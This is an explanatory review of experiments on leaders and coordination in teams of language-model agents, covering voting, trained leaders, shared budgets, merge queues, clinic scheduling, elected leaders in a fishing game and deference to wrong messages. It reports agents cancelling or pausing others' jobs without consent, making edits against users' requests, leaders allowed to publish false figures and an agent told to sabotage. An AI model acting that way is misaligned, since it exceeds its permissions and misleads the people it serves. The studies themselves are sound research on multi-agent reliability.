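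Kwak used three openly available models (gpt-oss-120b, Llama 4 Scout and Gemma 4 31B) and four kinds of task: general-knowledge questions, choosing the likelier explanation of an event, judging whether behaviour is socially acceptable, and a mixture of all three. In all 12 pairings of model and task, the transactional leader scored within 1.3 points of a simple vote on the first answers. Two of the three agents nearly always agreed at the start, so the leader accepted their answer and stopped. Its one real advantage was using 30 to 39 per cent fewer tokens than a flat discussion.

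The other two styles did more, but this rarely improved the score. The only clear gain over the flat team was on social judgements with Llama 4 Scout, where the situational leader scored 51.3 per cent, 8 points more than flat discussion and 8.7 more than the vote. The first majority was unreliable in this case, with the vote right only 42.7 per cent of the time.

An unreliable majority was not enough, however, as these scores show:

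| Task and model | First vote | Flat | Transactional | Transformational | Situational |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social judgements, Llama 4 Scout | 42.7 | 43.3 | 43.0 | 48.3 | 51.3 |
| Social judgements, Gemma 4 | 38.7 | 38.3 | 38.7 | 39.7 | 38.0 |
| Hard mathematics, Llama 4 Scout | 60.4 | 73.6 | 72.0 | 66.4 | 68.0 |
| Hard mathematics, Gemma 4 | 78.4 | 94.4 | 90.0 | 86.4 | 85.6 |

Gemma's first votes on social judgements were even worse than Llama's, but reopening the discussion didn't help because the agents rarely found the right answer on a second try. In mathematics they often did, but without a leader. Checking the working tends to reveal a wrong number, so free discussion corrected more mistakes than any of the three styles did.

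A leader therefore helps only when the first majority is often wrong and the agents could do better but would not do so through discussion alone. Kwak found this combination in one pairing and calls the explanation a hypothesis.

### A majority rescued and a majority spoiled

Two of Kwak's transcripts, both from Llama 4 Scout under the situational leader, show the benefit and the drawback. The agents had to call a behaviour acceptable, unacceptable or dependent on context.

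In one question, somebody's partner drags them to a film they don't want to see. The people who labelled the data chose "unacceptable" as the right answer. One agent gave that answer and the other two said "acceptable", so a majority vote would have produced the wrong answer. The leader saw the split and told all three to explore. The lone agent kept its answer, one of the others switched to it, giving the right answer a majority, and the third changed to "depends on context".

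The other question was about feeding leftovers to a pet against a vet's advice. All three agents correctly answered "unacceptable". But they worded their reasons differently and used several words that the leader's rule treats as signs of conflict, so the leader reopened the discussion. All three then switched to "depends on context", which was wrong.

Such cases can be tallied like good and bad overrides of a leader, by subtracting the answers spoiled from the answers corrected. For this model and task, the leader corrected 49 of the 172 wrong first majorities and spoiled 23 of the 128 right ones, for a net gain of 26 questions out of 300, or 8.7 points. Over all 12 pairings, the leader corrected 14 per cent of wrong majorities and spoiled 4.1 per cent of right ones, so it raised accuracy only where the first vote was wrong more than about 23 per cent of the time.

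Even the one clear success is open to doubt, because Kwak left out every social question whose right answer was "acceptable", on the grounds that such questions seldom call for handling dissent. Anything that makes agents less inclined to answer "acceptable" will therefore raise the score, whether or not their judgement improves. In the two transcripts above, and in a third where the leader failed to rescue the team, no agent answered "acceptable" after the discussion reopened. In another set of runs, reopening discussions at random gained 4.7 points over the flat team, while the situational rule gained 8.7. So a little over half of the gain may come simply from giving the agents a second look, and the rest seems to depend on reopening the right discussions.

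Kwak also tested a language model as leader, using another copy of the members' model. This coordinator read the members' answers, wrote free-form guidance, and decided when to stop. With gpt-oss-120b, it scored within a point of the vote. With Llama 4 Scout, it gained at most 3 points, which could be chance, and on social judgements it scored 6 points below the situational rule. With Gemma 4, it scored 5.7 to 8.3 points below the vote and 7.6 to 10 below the flat team across all four tasks. On social judgements, it replaced 24 per cent of Gemma's correct majority answers with wrong ones and corrected under 2 per cent of the incorrect majority answers.

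This is the more relevant result for anyone planning to put "you are the leader" in a prompt. A leader that runs on the same model as the members is no more likely to know the answer, but its doubts influence the team more than theirs do.

### Teams that average away their best member

Flat teams also have drawbacks. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they make use of a member that knows more than the rest. Four agents gave individual opinions, discussed them for four rounds, and then voted.

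One task was a classic exercise from research on human groups, in which a crew stranded on the Moon ranks 15 items by how useful they are for survival. One agent, the expert, received NASA's reasoning about the items. The error score adds up how many places each item is from its position in NASA's ranking. Working alone, the expert had an average error of 14.8. Its team had an error of 25.1 when the other agents did not know who the expert was, and 25.4 when they did.

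The instructions in the second case told every agent to adopt the expert's complete ranking as a baseline, change it only for a clear reason, and avoid averaging. This comes close to appointing an advisory leader, but it had no visible effect. In one transcript, the expert argued that a portable heater should stay near the bottom of the list because the crew was on the sunlit side and the suits controlled their own temperature. A teammate praised the argument but proposed moving the heater up to eighth place as a compromise.

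Teams did worse when their agents proposed more compromises and better when they deferred to the expert. Teams of eight also fell further behind their expert than teams of two. These are correlations, and the agents ran on Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, which are now old models. In a similar exercise about ranking candidates for student president, naming the expert did help, reducing the error from 6.1 to 4.6, but the expert alone had an error of 2.5.

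Pappu and colleagues also gave exam questions to teams that mixed stronger and weaker models, up to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The evidence here is weaker than the paper's title suggests. They report losses of 6.3 to 41.1 per cent relative to the "expert", but they define the expert as whichever member got that question right. A team therefore matches this standard only if it correctly answers every question that any member got right, even by a lucky guess. No single model met the standard either, and the best one typically fell 5 to 15 per cent short.

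On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, at least one team member answered correctly 46.5 per cent of the time. The team scored 29 per cent, or 35 per cent when told which member had the most expertise on each question. Across the five exams, this hint closed between a third and just over half of the gap between the team's score and the share of questions that at least one member got right. Not knowing whom to believe therefore explained a good part of the gap, although Pappu and colleagues attribute it mainly to the teams' failure to defer to their experts.

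Giving an expert the last word would avoid the compromises, but someone would have to know in advance which agent was the expert. Nobody knew this on the exams, where the expert changed from one question to the next. A team that learned to defer more readily would also defer to a mistaken authority. Compromise had one benefit here, because it also reduced the influence of an agent that the researchers had told to sabotage the ranking.

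### Facts that only one agent holds

Some questions have one right answer that no member of a team can work out alone. Suppose four agents have to choose between two houses. All of them know that one house is cheaper and larger, but only one knows that its foundations are sinking. Psychologists call a problem a hidden profile when the facts that everyone shares point to the wrong choice and facts held by single members point to the right one.

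Anthropic ran 400 such decisions with each of several Claude models, in flat groups of four that discussed the options and voted. Most models' groups chose correctly 17 to 36 per cent of the time, below the 50 per cent expected from tossing a coin. Claude Mythos 5 groups were right about 85 per cent of the time. A single agent that had all the facts was right nearly every time, so the reasoning was easy. The groups failed because agents either kept the decisive fact to themselves or didn't press it when the others seemed to agree on a different option.

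A leader that only picks one of the members' answers can't help if all four prefer the wrong house. The leader would have to steer the discussion by asking each member what it knows that the others have not mentioned. The experiment had no teams with a leader, so we don't know whether an agent would do this well, but evidence from people is encouraging. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) gave groups of three people a similar problem. The share of correct decisions rose from 32.6 to 56.5 per cent when a language model that did not know the answer summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and argued against early agreement.

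A member with the decisive fact would also be well placed to correct a leader, but it would have to speak up against the majority, which most of the models did badly even in teams without a leader. The Mythos 5 result suggests that better models will largely fix this problem even if the team's structure stays the same.

### Training the leader

The leaders in all of these experiments were ordinary models with a prompt. In *How to Train a Leader*, Estornell, Ton and colleagues (2025) trained one model to lead and left its teammates unchanged. The leader was Qwen2.5 7B, and its three teammates ran on Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 models of similar size. Each teammate answers the question, then the leader reads their reasoning and writes its own answer. The teammates read the leader's answer and revise theirs. This cycle runs five times, and the leader's last answer is the team's final answer.

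Training starts with worked examples in which the leader sets off on a wrong line and corrects itself. Then comes reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever led to success. Each practice prompt contains a question and one answer from each teammate. The leader tries the same prompt several times and gets a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, plus a reward for correct formatting. The training signal for attempt *i* is its reward minus the average for the group,

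*A*ᵢ = *R*ᵢ − mean(*R*).

If two of eight attempts are right, for example, the average is 0.25. Each right attempt then scores +0.75 and becomes more likely, while each wrong one scores −0.25 and becomes less likely. The leader isn't told which teammate to trust, so it has to learn that from which of its own answers are right. Estornell and colleagues also dropped questions that the teammates answered correctly at least three-quarters of the time, because copying the teammates' answers would have been enough.

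These are the scores, in per cent, on a general-knowledge exam (MMLU), a set of reasoning puzzles (BIG-Bench Hard) and competition mathematics (MATH):

| | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model alone | 73.4 | 73.3 | 66.6 |
| Untrained leader with team | 73.1 | 76.4 | 69.7 |
| Flat debate, copies of one model | 75.9 | 79.9 | 72.0 |
| Flat debate, different models | 77.1 | 78.5 | 65.3 |
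| Trained leader alone | 75.7 | 85.5 | 72.9 |
| Trained leader with team | 78.2 | 88.2 | 76.2 |

The team with an untrained leader scored 2 to 4 points lower than a flat debate among copies of one model on all three tests. Training the leader raised the team's scores by 5.1, 11.8 and 6.5 points, enough to beat both kinds of flat team on every test.

Most of that improvement, however, came from the leader becoming better at answering questions itself rather than using its team better. The trained leader scored 2.5 to 3.3 points more with its teammates than without them, but the untrained leader already gained 3.1 points from its team on the puzzles and on mathematics. MMLU was the only test where the team helped the trained leader but not the untrained one. Practising with the teammates' answers still helped. When working alone on the puzzles, the leader trained with those answers scored 85.5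 per cent, while a model trained with the same kind of reinforcement learning but without the answers scored 79.1 per cent.

The trained leader learned to do more than choose among its teammates' answers. Estornell and colleagues trained another leader that always adopted one teammate's answer, and it scored 3 to 11 points lower. The full leader's advantage was especially clear when few of its teammates were right, which is when a leader most needs to overrule its team. A prompt can authorize an agent to overrule its team, but it gives the agent no practice in judging when to do so. Kwak's free-form coordinator was free to intervene, and with Gemma its interventions mostly turned right answers into wrong ones.

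This kind of training needs thousands of questions with known answers, so that every attempt gets a reliable reward. A leader that assigns coding work over several hours is harder to train this way, because a bad decision may not show up until much later.

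## Experiments in which each agent serves a different person

Members of a team usually share a goal, even if they disagree about how to reach it. But when several people each send their own agent to work on the same calendar, budget or code repository, each agent has a reason to put its own user first, and a leader has to choose between conflicting requests.

Paliskara and colleagues studied this situation with 77 scenarios in four environments: a shared budget for computing jobs, a queue for software changes, a clinic's calendar, and group orders and bookings. They used up to five models, including Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, and usually ran each scenario 20 times. In every environment, they compared a single agent serving all the users with teams that had one agent per user. The agents in some teams could message each other, but those in "silent" teams could not. The individual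 requests were easy for these models, so differences in their results should mostly reflect how well the agents coordinated.

### A budget too small for everyone

The first environment has 4, 8 or 16 researchers, who each ask for a set of computing jobs to run overnight. All the jobs draw on one token budget. In one scenario, Nadia has 40 jobs that provide evidence for Monday's product-launch review. Viktor has ten experiments for a paper, and the later ones are less useful than the first few. Omar has 40 routine tests, and Rosa has a two-stage job that can wait until Friday. Together the jobs need 288 million tokens, but the budget is 100 million.

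The jobs start automatically, so doing nothing is a bad choice. At their planned rates, they would use up the budget in a little over five hours, while each user's work needs 15. Nearly everything would stop about a third of the way through, and unfinished jobs earn no credit. A sensible plan might finish all of Nadia's jobs and five of Viktor's, using 99 million tokens, and cancel the other 47 jobs at the start. Omar's and Rosa's agents would have to accept that, or another agent would have to cancel their jobs, which the software allows.

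The score is the value of the finished jobs as a share of the best achievable value. The sole agent scored 64 per cent with Opus 5 and 32 per cent with Sonnet 5. Teams that could exchange messages scored 30 and 12 per cent, and silent teams scored 7 and 2 per cent.

Agents in larger teams were more passive. With Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever tried to change a job fell from 66 per cent in teams of four to 10 per cent in teams of sixteen. With GPT-5.6-sol, it fell from 82 to 25 per cent. Paliskara and colleagues found that the best predictor of the larger teams' low scores was the share of tokens spent on jobs that never finished.

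Some agents did make cuts, but to other people's jobs. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or paused a teammate's job without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, compared with 0.59 times for Sonnet 5 and never for Opus 5. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario. This is only a correlation, but it is what one would expect when the budget can't cover everyone and nobody is responsible for turning requests down.

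In *CooperBench*, a test based on real open-source software, coding agents' success rate was also an average of 30 per cent lower when they worked together than when they worked alone. Even agents that could talk to each other often failed to do what they had promised.

### Exclusive and advisory leaders

Paliskara and colleagues then added a leader to the Claude teams, an extra agent with no jobs of its own. Every user still had a separate agent. An exclusive leader had the only tools for pausing, cancelling or resizing jobs, while under an advisory leader the members kept theirs. No other published experiment comes as close to comparing a leader that members can override with one they can't.

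Both kinds of leader had instructions that gave them the final word. Under these instructions, they were to treat all the jobs as one portfolio, use tokens where they would do the most good rather than aim for equal shares, and settle on a plan within 15 minutes. Each kind of leader had five versions: one with these instructions alone, three that each added one of the following clauses, and one that added all three.

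- The value clause told the leader to rank work strictly by value per unit of resource. Information from members could correct the leader's estimates, but being helpful or persistent could not earn anyone more tokens.
- The release clause told the leader to give a specific reason for any tokens it held in reserve, and a time at which it would release them.
- The deference clause went to the members. It told them to report their numbers promptly, follow the plan without reopening the argument, and raise only new facts.

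All ten versions beat the leaderless team at every team size, by 13 to 57 percentage points. Exclusive and advisory leaders with the value clause also beat the sole agent in groups of four and eight users, but not sixteen. Adding the release and deference clauses to the value clause changed the overall score by less than one point.

These gains are much larger than any a leader produced in the experiments where agents shared a goal. But the leader also had instructions that the other arrangements lacked. Nobody told the leaderless team to treat the jobs as one portfolio, and the sole agent's request ended with "Do your best for everyone", which is nearly the opposite of the advice the leader got. A sole agent with the leader's instructions might have done considerably better, so the comparison doesn't show that a led team is better for small groups.

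The highest-scoring version had an exclusive leader with the value clause. This is weak evidence for taking the members' tools away, because one of the ten versions had to score highest, and an advisory leader with the same clause also beat the sole agent at the two smaller sizes. Letting members keep the power to override their leader evidently did not ruin the plan.

Paliskara and colleagues tested leaders only with the two Claude models, and the result could be different with other models. Claude agents rarely interfered with anyone else's jobs even without a leader, so they were unlikely to undermine an advisory leader. The GPT and Qwen agents interfered several times per run, so an exclusive leader might be much more useful for them.

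The environment also does not measure how much time members would lose waiting for an exclusive leader. Agents act one at a time on a simulated clock. Reading and sending messages take no time, and each change to a job takes one minute, whoever makes it. A leader that cancels 47 jobs alone therefore takes the same 47 minutes as four members sharing the task. On a real cluster, the members could cancel their own jobs at the same time.

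Missing data make the comparison even less certain. The researchers dropped nearly half of Sonnet 5's runs with a leader, but only about 4 per cent of Opus 5's, because of errors at the model providers, mostly rate limits and overloads. In Sonnet 5's groups of eight users, 57 per cent of the runs with an exclusive leader remained, compared with 24 per cent of those with an advisory leader. If long or busy runs were more likely to hit an error, the remaining runs may not be comparable.

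None of these experiments tests whether correcting a leader helps. Nobody planted a mistake in the leader's plan, and no version invited members to challenge it. Members under an advisory leader could have restarted a job that the leader had cancelled, but Paliskara and colleagues do not report how often they did. The deference clause came closest to a ban on correction, but its lack of effect is hard to interpret. All members were already told to accept the leader's decisions, so they may have rarely argued even without the clause. The pooled comparison added the release clause at the same time, and the two clauses could have had small, opposite effects.

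### When a list of priorities replaces the leader

The second environment more clearly separates the effect of the leader from the effect of the instructions. Four users each want a bug fixed and the fix merged into a shared code repository before a release deadline. Every change has to pass automatic tests on one or two shared machines, and there isn't time to test them all. In the hardest of the three scenarios, a single machine has 105 minutes for 130 minutes of tests, so the best plan is to drop one change. It is clear from the users' messages which fix matters least. One fix closes a security hole that support staff are already handling complaints about, while another corrects how some examples look in the documentation.

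The leader in these experiments could only advise, because the members kept their tools and merged their own changes. A leader with no guidance about priorities lowered scores in the hardest scenario, from 65 to 38 per cent of the best plan for Opus 5 and from 55 to 44 per cent for Sonnet 5. A leader with the portfolio instructions and all three clauses still scored below the sole agent in every scenario, by 2 to 25 points.

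Paliskara and colleagues also tried giving the agents a priority order set by a human release manager. These are the scores in per cent, with averages over the three scenarios:

| Arrangement | Opus 5, hardest | Opus 5, average | Sonnet 5, hardest | Sonnet 5, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sole agent | 79 | 92 | 79 | 93 |
| Team without a leader | 65 | 81 | 55 | 78 |
| Members know the order | 97 | 96 | 67 | 83 |
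| Members know the order and that the last change is out | 83 | 81 | 95 | 98 |
| Leader and members know the order | 45 | 76 | 67 | 83 |
| Leader and members know the order, and the leader drops the last change | 95 | 97 | 96 | 97 |

The four rows with a priority order come from only four or five runs per scenario, so differences of a few points are not meaningful. It is still fairly clear that, with suitable instructions, teams without a leader did as well as those with one, which reached 97 per cent with both models. Opus 5 agents needed only the priority order. Sonnet 5 agents also needed to be told that the owner of the last change should stand down, perhaps because an agent that knows it is fourth in the queue may still take a chance and start its tests.

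Adding a leader that knew the order but had not been told to drop anything did not improve Sonnet 5's results, and it made Opus 5's considerably worse than giving the members the same list did. Success depended on abandoning a particular change early, and in the successful versions a person had effectively made that decision in advance. So even the 97 per cent result isn't evidence that an agent can set the priorities itself.

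Instructions without a leader or a list helped Opus 5 much more than Sonnet 5. A charter told the members to treat the four changes as one release and rank them by value per minute of testing. It raised Opus 5's score in the hardest scenario from 65 to 81 per cent, but Sonnet 5's only from 55 to 58. When the charter also explained that value meant the consequences for the users, Opus 5 scored 100 per cent and Sonnet 5 scored 59.

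A leader helped a lot with the token budget but little in the merge queue. One reason is that the budget teams were wasting most of their tokens, so they had more room for improvement. Another may be time pressure. Each round of turns in the merge queue takes five minutes, so a team that waits one round for its leader loses nearly 5 per cent of its time. With the token budget, waiting for a message had no penalty. The researchers didn't test these explanations, but a leader that delays a decision should do the most damage where time is scarce.

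### Reserving the last step for a leader

In the third environment, groups of 4, 8 or 16 users leave a shared meal order or a group booking to their agents. One user in each scenario makes a request that affects what the others can have. For example, Darius, who has coeliac disease, left a note asking the team not to spend its dinner budget on special gluten-free dishes for him. Two ordinary side dishes without gluten are enough. The plan that follows his note costs $91.90 of the $92 budget. An agent might order him a special meal to be helpful, but that would go against his wishes and use money that the others need.

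The sole agent honoured such requests in 88 per cent of runs with Opus 5 and 75 per cent with Sonnet 5, compared with 44 and 37 per cent for teams with messages. Agents in the teams usually passed the request on. In 94 to 99 per cent of the team runs that ended in an order or booking, another agent had sent the request to the agent that completed it. But that agent had the request in its context in only 47 to 67 per cent of cases. Messages stayed in a queue until the recipient finished its current turn, so an agent could pay for dinner before reading the request.

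Paliskara and colleagues repeated runs that had failed. When they changed nothing, 45.5 per cent of the repeats succeeded with Opus 5 and 30.3 per cent with Sonnet 5, which shows how much chance affects these results. Allowing only a leader to check out made little difference, with success rates of 47.4 per cent for Opus 5 and 29.4 per cent for Sonnet 5. But when the software refused to complete an order until the agent had read its messages, the rates rose to 73.1 per cent for Opus 5 and 62.3 per cent for Sonnet 5.

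Unsurprisingly, this kind of leader made no difference. In the normal version, only the agent that created the shared cart could check out, so one agent already controlled that step. The change only determined which agent that was, and the leader could also order before reading its messages. The leader didn't have to direct the others either, so the result is evidence about reserving a tool for one agent, not about leadership in general.

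The agents also interfered with one another's choices. In 65 to 77 per cent of team runs, depending on the model, at least one edit went against a user's request and made that user's order or booking worse. Paliskara and colleagues call these edits overrides, although the teams had no leader. In a separate test, they gave the Claude teams house rules, including one against changing another person's items before that person's agent had agreed. Success rose to 58 per cent with Opus 5 and 61 per cent with Sonnet 5. Harmful edits to other users' items fell by 25 per cent with Opus 5 and 58 per cent with Sonnet 5, but more than 90 per cent of the remaining ones were still made before the affected user's agent had sent any message.

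This suggests that a sentence in the prompt is an unreliable way to control who may change what. The rule did reduce interference, but the software check on unread messages worked better than either the rule or the leader, probably because the agents couldn't forget it.

### A permission that agents did not use

The clinic had no leaders, but its agents had something close to correction permission. Between 17 and 52 agents each handled callers to a clinic whose calendar was full. To fit in an urgent patient, an agent had to move someone's routine appointment and rebook that person. A memo told every agent to do this when the medical need was clear, even if another agent had made the booking. It said the agent should tell its colleague about the change, but was "informing them, not asking a favour".

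In half of the scenarios, the facts that made a case urgent came in separate calls. For example, a man who takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, rings to postpone next week's blood test. An hour later his daughter rings another agent about her inhaler and mentions that he has just started an antibiotic. The antibiotic can interact with warfarin, so he needs the test today. A single agent hears both calls, but in a team each of the two agents hears only one, so they have to combine what they heard.

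Teams did worse than the sole agent at this with every model. Opus 5 teams succeeded with 70 per cent of such patients, compared with 85 per cent for the sole agent. Lack of information was only part of the reason. In 80 per cent of the cases that Opus 5 teams missed, at least one agent had all the relevant facts by the end of the morning. Often the agents didn't use their power to move another appointment. When the facts came in a single call, 75 per cent of the patients that Opus 5 missed got an appointment on a later day instead.

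Opus 5 teams scored 81.0 per cent when their agents couldn't message one another and 69.5 per cent when they could, counting only the runs that both kinds of team completed. Agents that couldn't send messages could still read one another's notes on patients' records.

Paliskara and colleagues then made the instructions stricter. Before an agent could end an urgent call without a booking, it had to check the day's routine appointments for one it could move. It also had to act on patient information that came from someone else, and to book the appointment before messaging colleagues. The teams' success rate rose from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent with Opus 5 and from 65.3 to 91.8 per cent with Sonnet 5. Agents working alone scored 84.3 and 74.2 per cent, but they didn't get the new instructions, so the teams' higher scores may be due to the instructions.

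Comparing the two sets of instructions given to the same teams is more useful. The original memo already allowed an agent to displace a colleague's booking, but performance improved greatly when the new instructions required agents to check for such a booking. The new instructions changed other things too, so the improvement can't be attributed to the check alone, but it suggests that agents may leave a permission unused until a procedure specifies when to use it. A member with permission to correct a leader could also leave it unused for this reason.

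### Electing a leader to protect a shared resource

All the leaders in these environments were appointed. GovSim, an earlier simulation, is well suited to testing elected leaders because its agents share a resource that they can easily destroy. In its best-known version, agents fish from the same lake. Each earns more by catching more, but if together they catch too much, the fish run out. All the agents have equal roles. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) notes that only a small fraction of the models in the original experiment sustained the resource.

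In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) added elections to this game. Their lake holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, 8 or 20 agents privately choose how much to catch, and the remaining fish then multiply by a random factor between 1 and 3. At the average factor of 2, a full lake can refill if 50 tons remain, so eight agents can catch 6.25 tons each. A run ends after six months, or sooner if the lake is nearly empty.

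In groups with elections, four agents are candidates and the rest are voters. The candidates are instructed to be anything from altruistic (caring mostly about others' income) to competitive (trying to do better than everyone else). Every month the candidates publish plans, the voters choose one, and the winner's plan is added to every agent's instructions. These elections offer voters competing policies, unlike those in the household experiment. After the catch, the leader sees how much each agent took, writes a report and opens a discussion.

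The leader can't enforce its plan, since every agent still decides its own catch. It can put false figures in its report, though rival candidates may challenge them. The leader is therefore only advisory, and the members can both override and replace it.

According to Faulkner and colleagues, groups with elections caught 55.4 per cent more fish than leaderless groups and survived 128.6 per cent longer. The averages they print for the eight combinations of model, group size and honesty instructions imply smaller gains, of about 43 and 58 per cent. Those are still large, but they varied a lot:

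- Eight GPT-4o agents with instructions to be honest caught 179 tons with elections and 118 without. Their lake lasted 4.5 months instead of 1.9.
- Eight GPT-4.1 agents with permission to deceive gained almost nothing. They caught 133 tons instead of 127, and the lake lasted about 3.4 months either way.
- Honest Gemini 2.5 Flash groups kept the lake alive for nearly six months even without a leader, but caught only 114 tons. With elections they caught 213, so here the leaders' main benefit was to get the group to fish more.

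The average total catch was also larger with elections than with fixed leaders, by 16.7 per cent according to Faulkner and colleagues and about 14 per cent when calculated from the averages printed in the paper. Most of this difference comes from the competitive fixed leaders, which usually emptied the lake in the first month. Without them, the difference falls to about 3 per cent. A fixed "prosocial" leader, which aims for everyone including itself to do well, led to a larger catch than elections in seven of the eight combinations. It also kept the shares more equal.

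An election is therefore most useful to a group that doesn't know which candidate is good. Voters chose sensibly, often giving the competitive candidates no votes, but the candidates' plans made the choice easy. One competitive candidate, under the honesty instructions, openly promised to give itself a significant portion of the quota. Voters would find it harder to reject a leader whose plan sounds fair but contains a mistake, and the experiment didn't test this. Because bad candidates rarely won, the experiment also provides little evidence about how quickly voters would remove a bad leader.

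The plan may have mattered more than who wrote it. Typical plans limited each agent to about five tons, and a shared limit makes it much easier for agents to restrain themselves. Posting the same limit in a leaderless group would have tested this, as the priority list did in the merge queue. Some of the gain might also have come from the altruistic candidates, who caught little themselves, but that can't explain all of it, because groups with only one prosocial leader did even better.

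It is also unclear whether a prosocial leader is best in other games. Faulkner and colleagues describe an earlier simulation called Port of Mars, in which less altruistic leaders helped a colony survive longer, possibly because they were better at pressing others to contribute. Both results may depend on the models used. The elections experiment used GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are all well behind current models.

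*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) also extends GovSim, replacing the leader's advice with rules that bind everyone. Five agents write the rules as short computer programs and vote on them. A rule can punish an agent for catching too much or remove it from the group. In the harshest settings, where the lake can't support all five, agents proposed laws that would have saved the group and then voted them down. The group had no leader who could adopt such a law without a majority. A leader with that power could have saved the others, but it could also have expelled members by mistake, with no vote to stop it.

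## Experiments that test whether a wrong leader is corrected

In the basic test of whether agents correct a wrong leader, researchers give an agent a message that contains an error, usually from an agent that worked on the task earlier or has a title such as "team leader". They also give the receiver a way to notice the error, such as the document that the message misreports, and count how often the receiver follows the message anyway. Ideally, the receiver also does the task without the message, which shows whether it could have found the right answer alone.

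For a team to correct its leader's error, a member has to detect the error, speak up or act on it, and, unless it can override the leader, get the leader to listen. If all three steps are needed and each succeeds 70 per cent of the time, the team corrects only about 34 per cent of errors. Permission to correct the leader has a direct effect only on the second step.

Leaders also make such errors on their own. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traces failed runs back to the point where they first went wrong. In a fifth of the failed runs of a system called CaptainAgent, the manager had given the group the wrong task. In 90 per cent of the failed runs of another system, Magentic-One, the record contained evidence that contradicted the mistake, but no agent used it.

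### Noticing the error

How easily agents detect an error depends on what it looks like. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) tested this by altering the results that agents received from their tools. Agents treated an explicit error message as a problem in 91.3 per cent of trials, but a plausible wrong value in 58.8 per cent. They also reported a problem in 26.8 per cent of the trials in which the tool had worked correctly.

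A leader's wrong order is usually more like the plausible wrong value than the error message. Suppose a member questions orders at the same rates as tool results, and the leader is right in 80 of 100 orders. The member would question about 12 of the 20 wrong orders and 21 of the 80 right ones, so nearly two-thirds of its objections would be mistaken. The real rates for orders may be quite different, but a member that catches most wrong orders can still be mistaken in most of its objections.

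Mistakes in code may be harder to spot. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) followed coding agents through chains of twenty requests from the histories of real software projects. Agents reviewing code could barely tell correct code from incorrect code, and later work built on the mistakes they missed.

### Following an answer that the receiver could have corrected

Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, separated errors that the agent receiving a message could have corrected from those it could not. One agent drafts an answer. A second agent receives the draft along with good evidence, such as the relevant passages or the layout of a database, and gives the final answer. The drafter is not a leader, and the second agent needs no permission to disagree. The experiment therefore tests whether the second agent detects errors in the draft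 and whether it follows them, without the influence of a leader's authority.

Here is what the main receiver, GPT-4o-mini, did when the draft was wrong, in per cent of cases:

| Task | Wrong drafts | Copied the error, could not have solved it | Copied the error, could have solved it | Ignored the error and was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries | 92 | 84 | 9 | 7 |
| Questions across several documents (LBMusique) | 70 | 66 | 6 | 4 |
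| Questions across several documents (HotpotQA) | 100 | 38 | 23 | 37 |
| Reading comprehension | 22 | 86 | 9 | 0 |

In 38 to 86 per cent of cases, the receiver copied an error that it could not have corrected, so permission to correct it would not have helped. In another 6 to 23 per cent, it could have solved the problem but followed the draft.

Those smaller figures understate deference because they are shares of all the wrong drafts, most of which the receiver could not have fixed. On HotpotQA, the receiver copied 23 of about 60 errors it could have corrected. On the database queries with wrong drafts, it got 17 right without seeing the draft and only 6 after seeing it. Gong and colleagues also report that, over all tasks and receivers, seeing the draft spoiled 11 per cent of the answers the receiver would have got right. That figure includes questions on which the draft was right, so it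 is also a poor estimate of what happens when a leader is wrong.

GPT-4o-mini is an old, small model, but newer receivers had the same problem. GLM-5, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.6-plus all scored 3 to 13 percentage points lower on four of the five tasks when they saw drafts from the weaker GPT-4o-mini.

Two of the usual remedies made no real difference: letting the receiver answer before it saw the draft, and telling it to give priority to the evidence. In the reasoning that the researchers checked, receivers cited the relevant evidence but still adopted the wrong answer. Telling the receiver exactly where the error was did help. A general warning helped less, and pointing to the wrong place didn't help at all. A member who tells the leader "the second query uses the wrong table" will therefore probably do more to correct the leader than one who says "please check this again".

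Removing suspect drafts is worthwhile only if the system can identify them reliably. On the database queries, where 61 per cent of drafts were wrong, removal helped if at least 66 per cent of the removed drafts were wrong. On a set of questions where 13 per cent of drafts were wrong, the threshold was 94 per cent. Permission to correct the leader works in the same way, since fewer mistaken overrides can be tolerated when the leader is better.

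### Whether rank makes the difference

In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a single remark about seniority had a large effect in a test where five agents handle a medical case in turn. One agent adds risk scores, and another recommends the treatment that clinical guidelines call for. A third plays a biased senior clinician and recommends the wrong treatment. An auditor then checks for allergies and dangerous doses, and the last agent writes the final plan.

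The auditor and the final agent chose the right treatment in all ten runs in which they were not told that the clinician was an authority. In ten other runs, their instructions described the clinician as highly experienced but also said that authorities can be wrong, and they chose the wrong treatment every time.

A ten-to-nil result is unlikely to be due to chance. But the test covers only one pipeline and one wording, and ten runs without an error are compatible with a true error rate of up to about 30 per cent, so the same all-or-nothing split shouldn't be expected elsewhere. The warning about authorities resembles a weak permission to correct the leader. No run had the praise without the warning, so the warning's effect is unknown, but it clearly wasn't enough to prevent the errors.

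*Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026) found almost the opposite, that the strength of an authority hardly matters. Groups of 20 agents discussed a policy, such as making everyone return to the office. Sixteen of the agents were told that they privately opposed it. The policy had one of five levels of backing, from a few people mentioning it casually to an order from the top. At every level, 80 to 88 per cent of the opponents, averaged over eight models, failed to object in public, and the figure was highest with the weakest backing.

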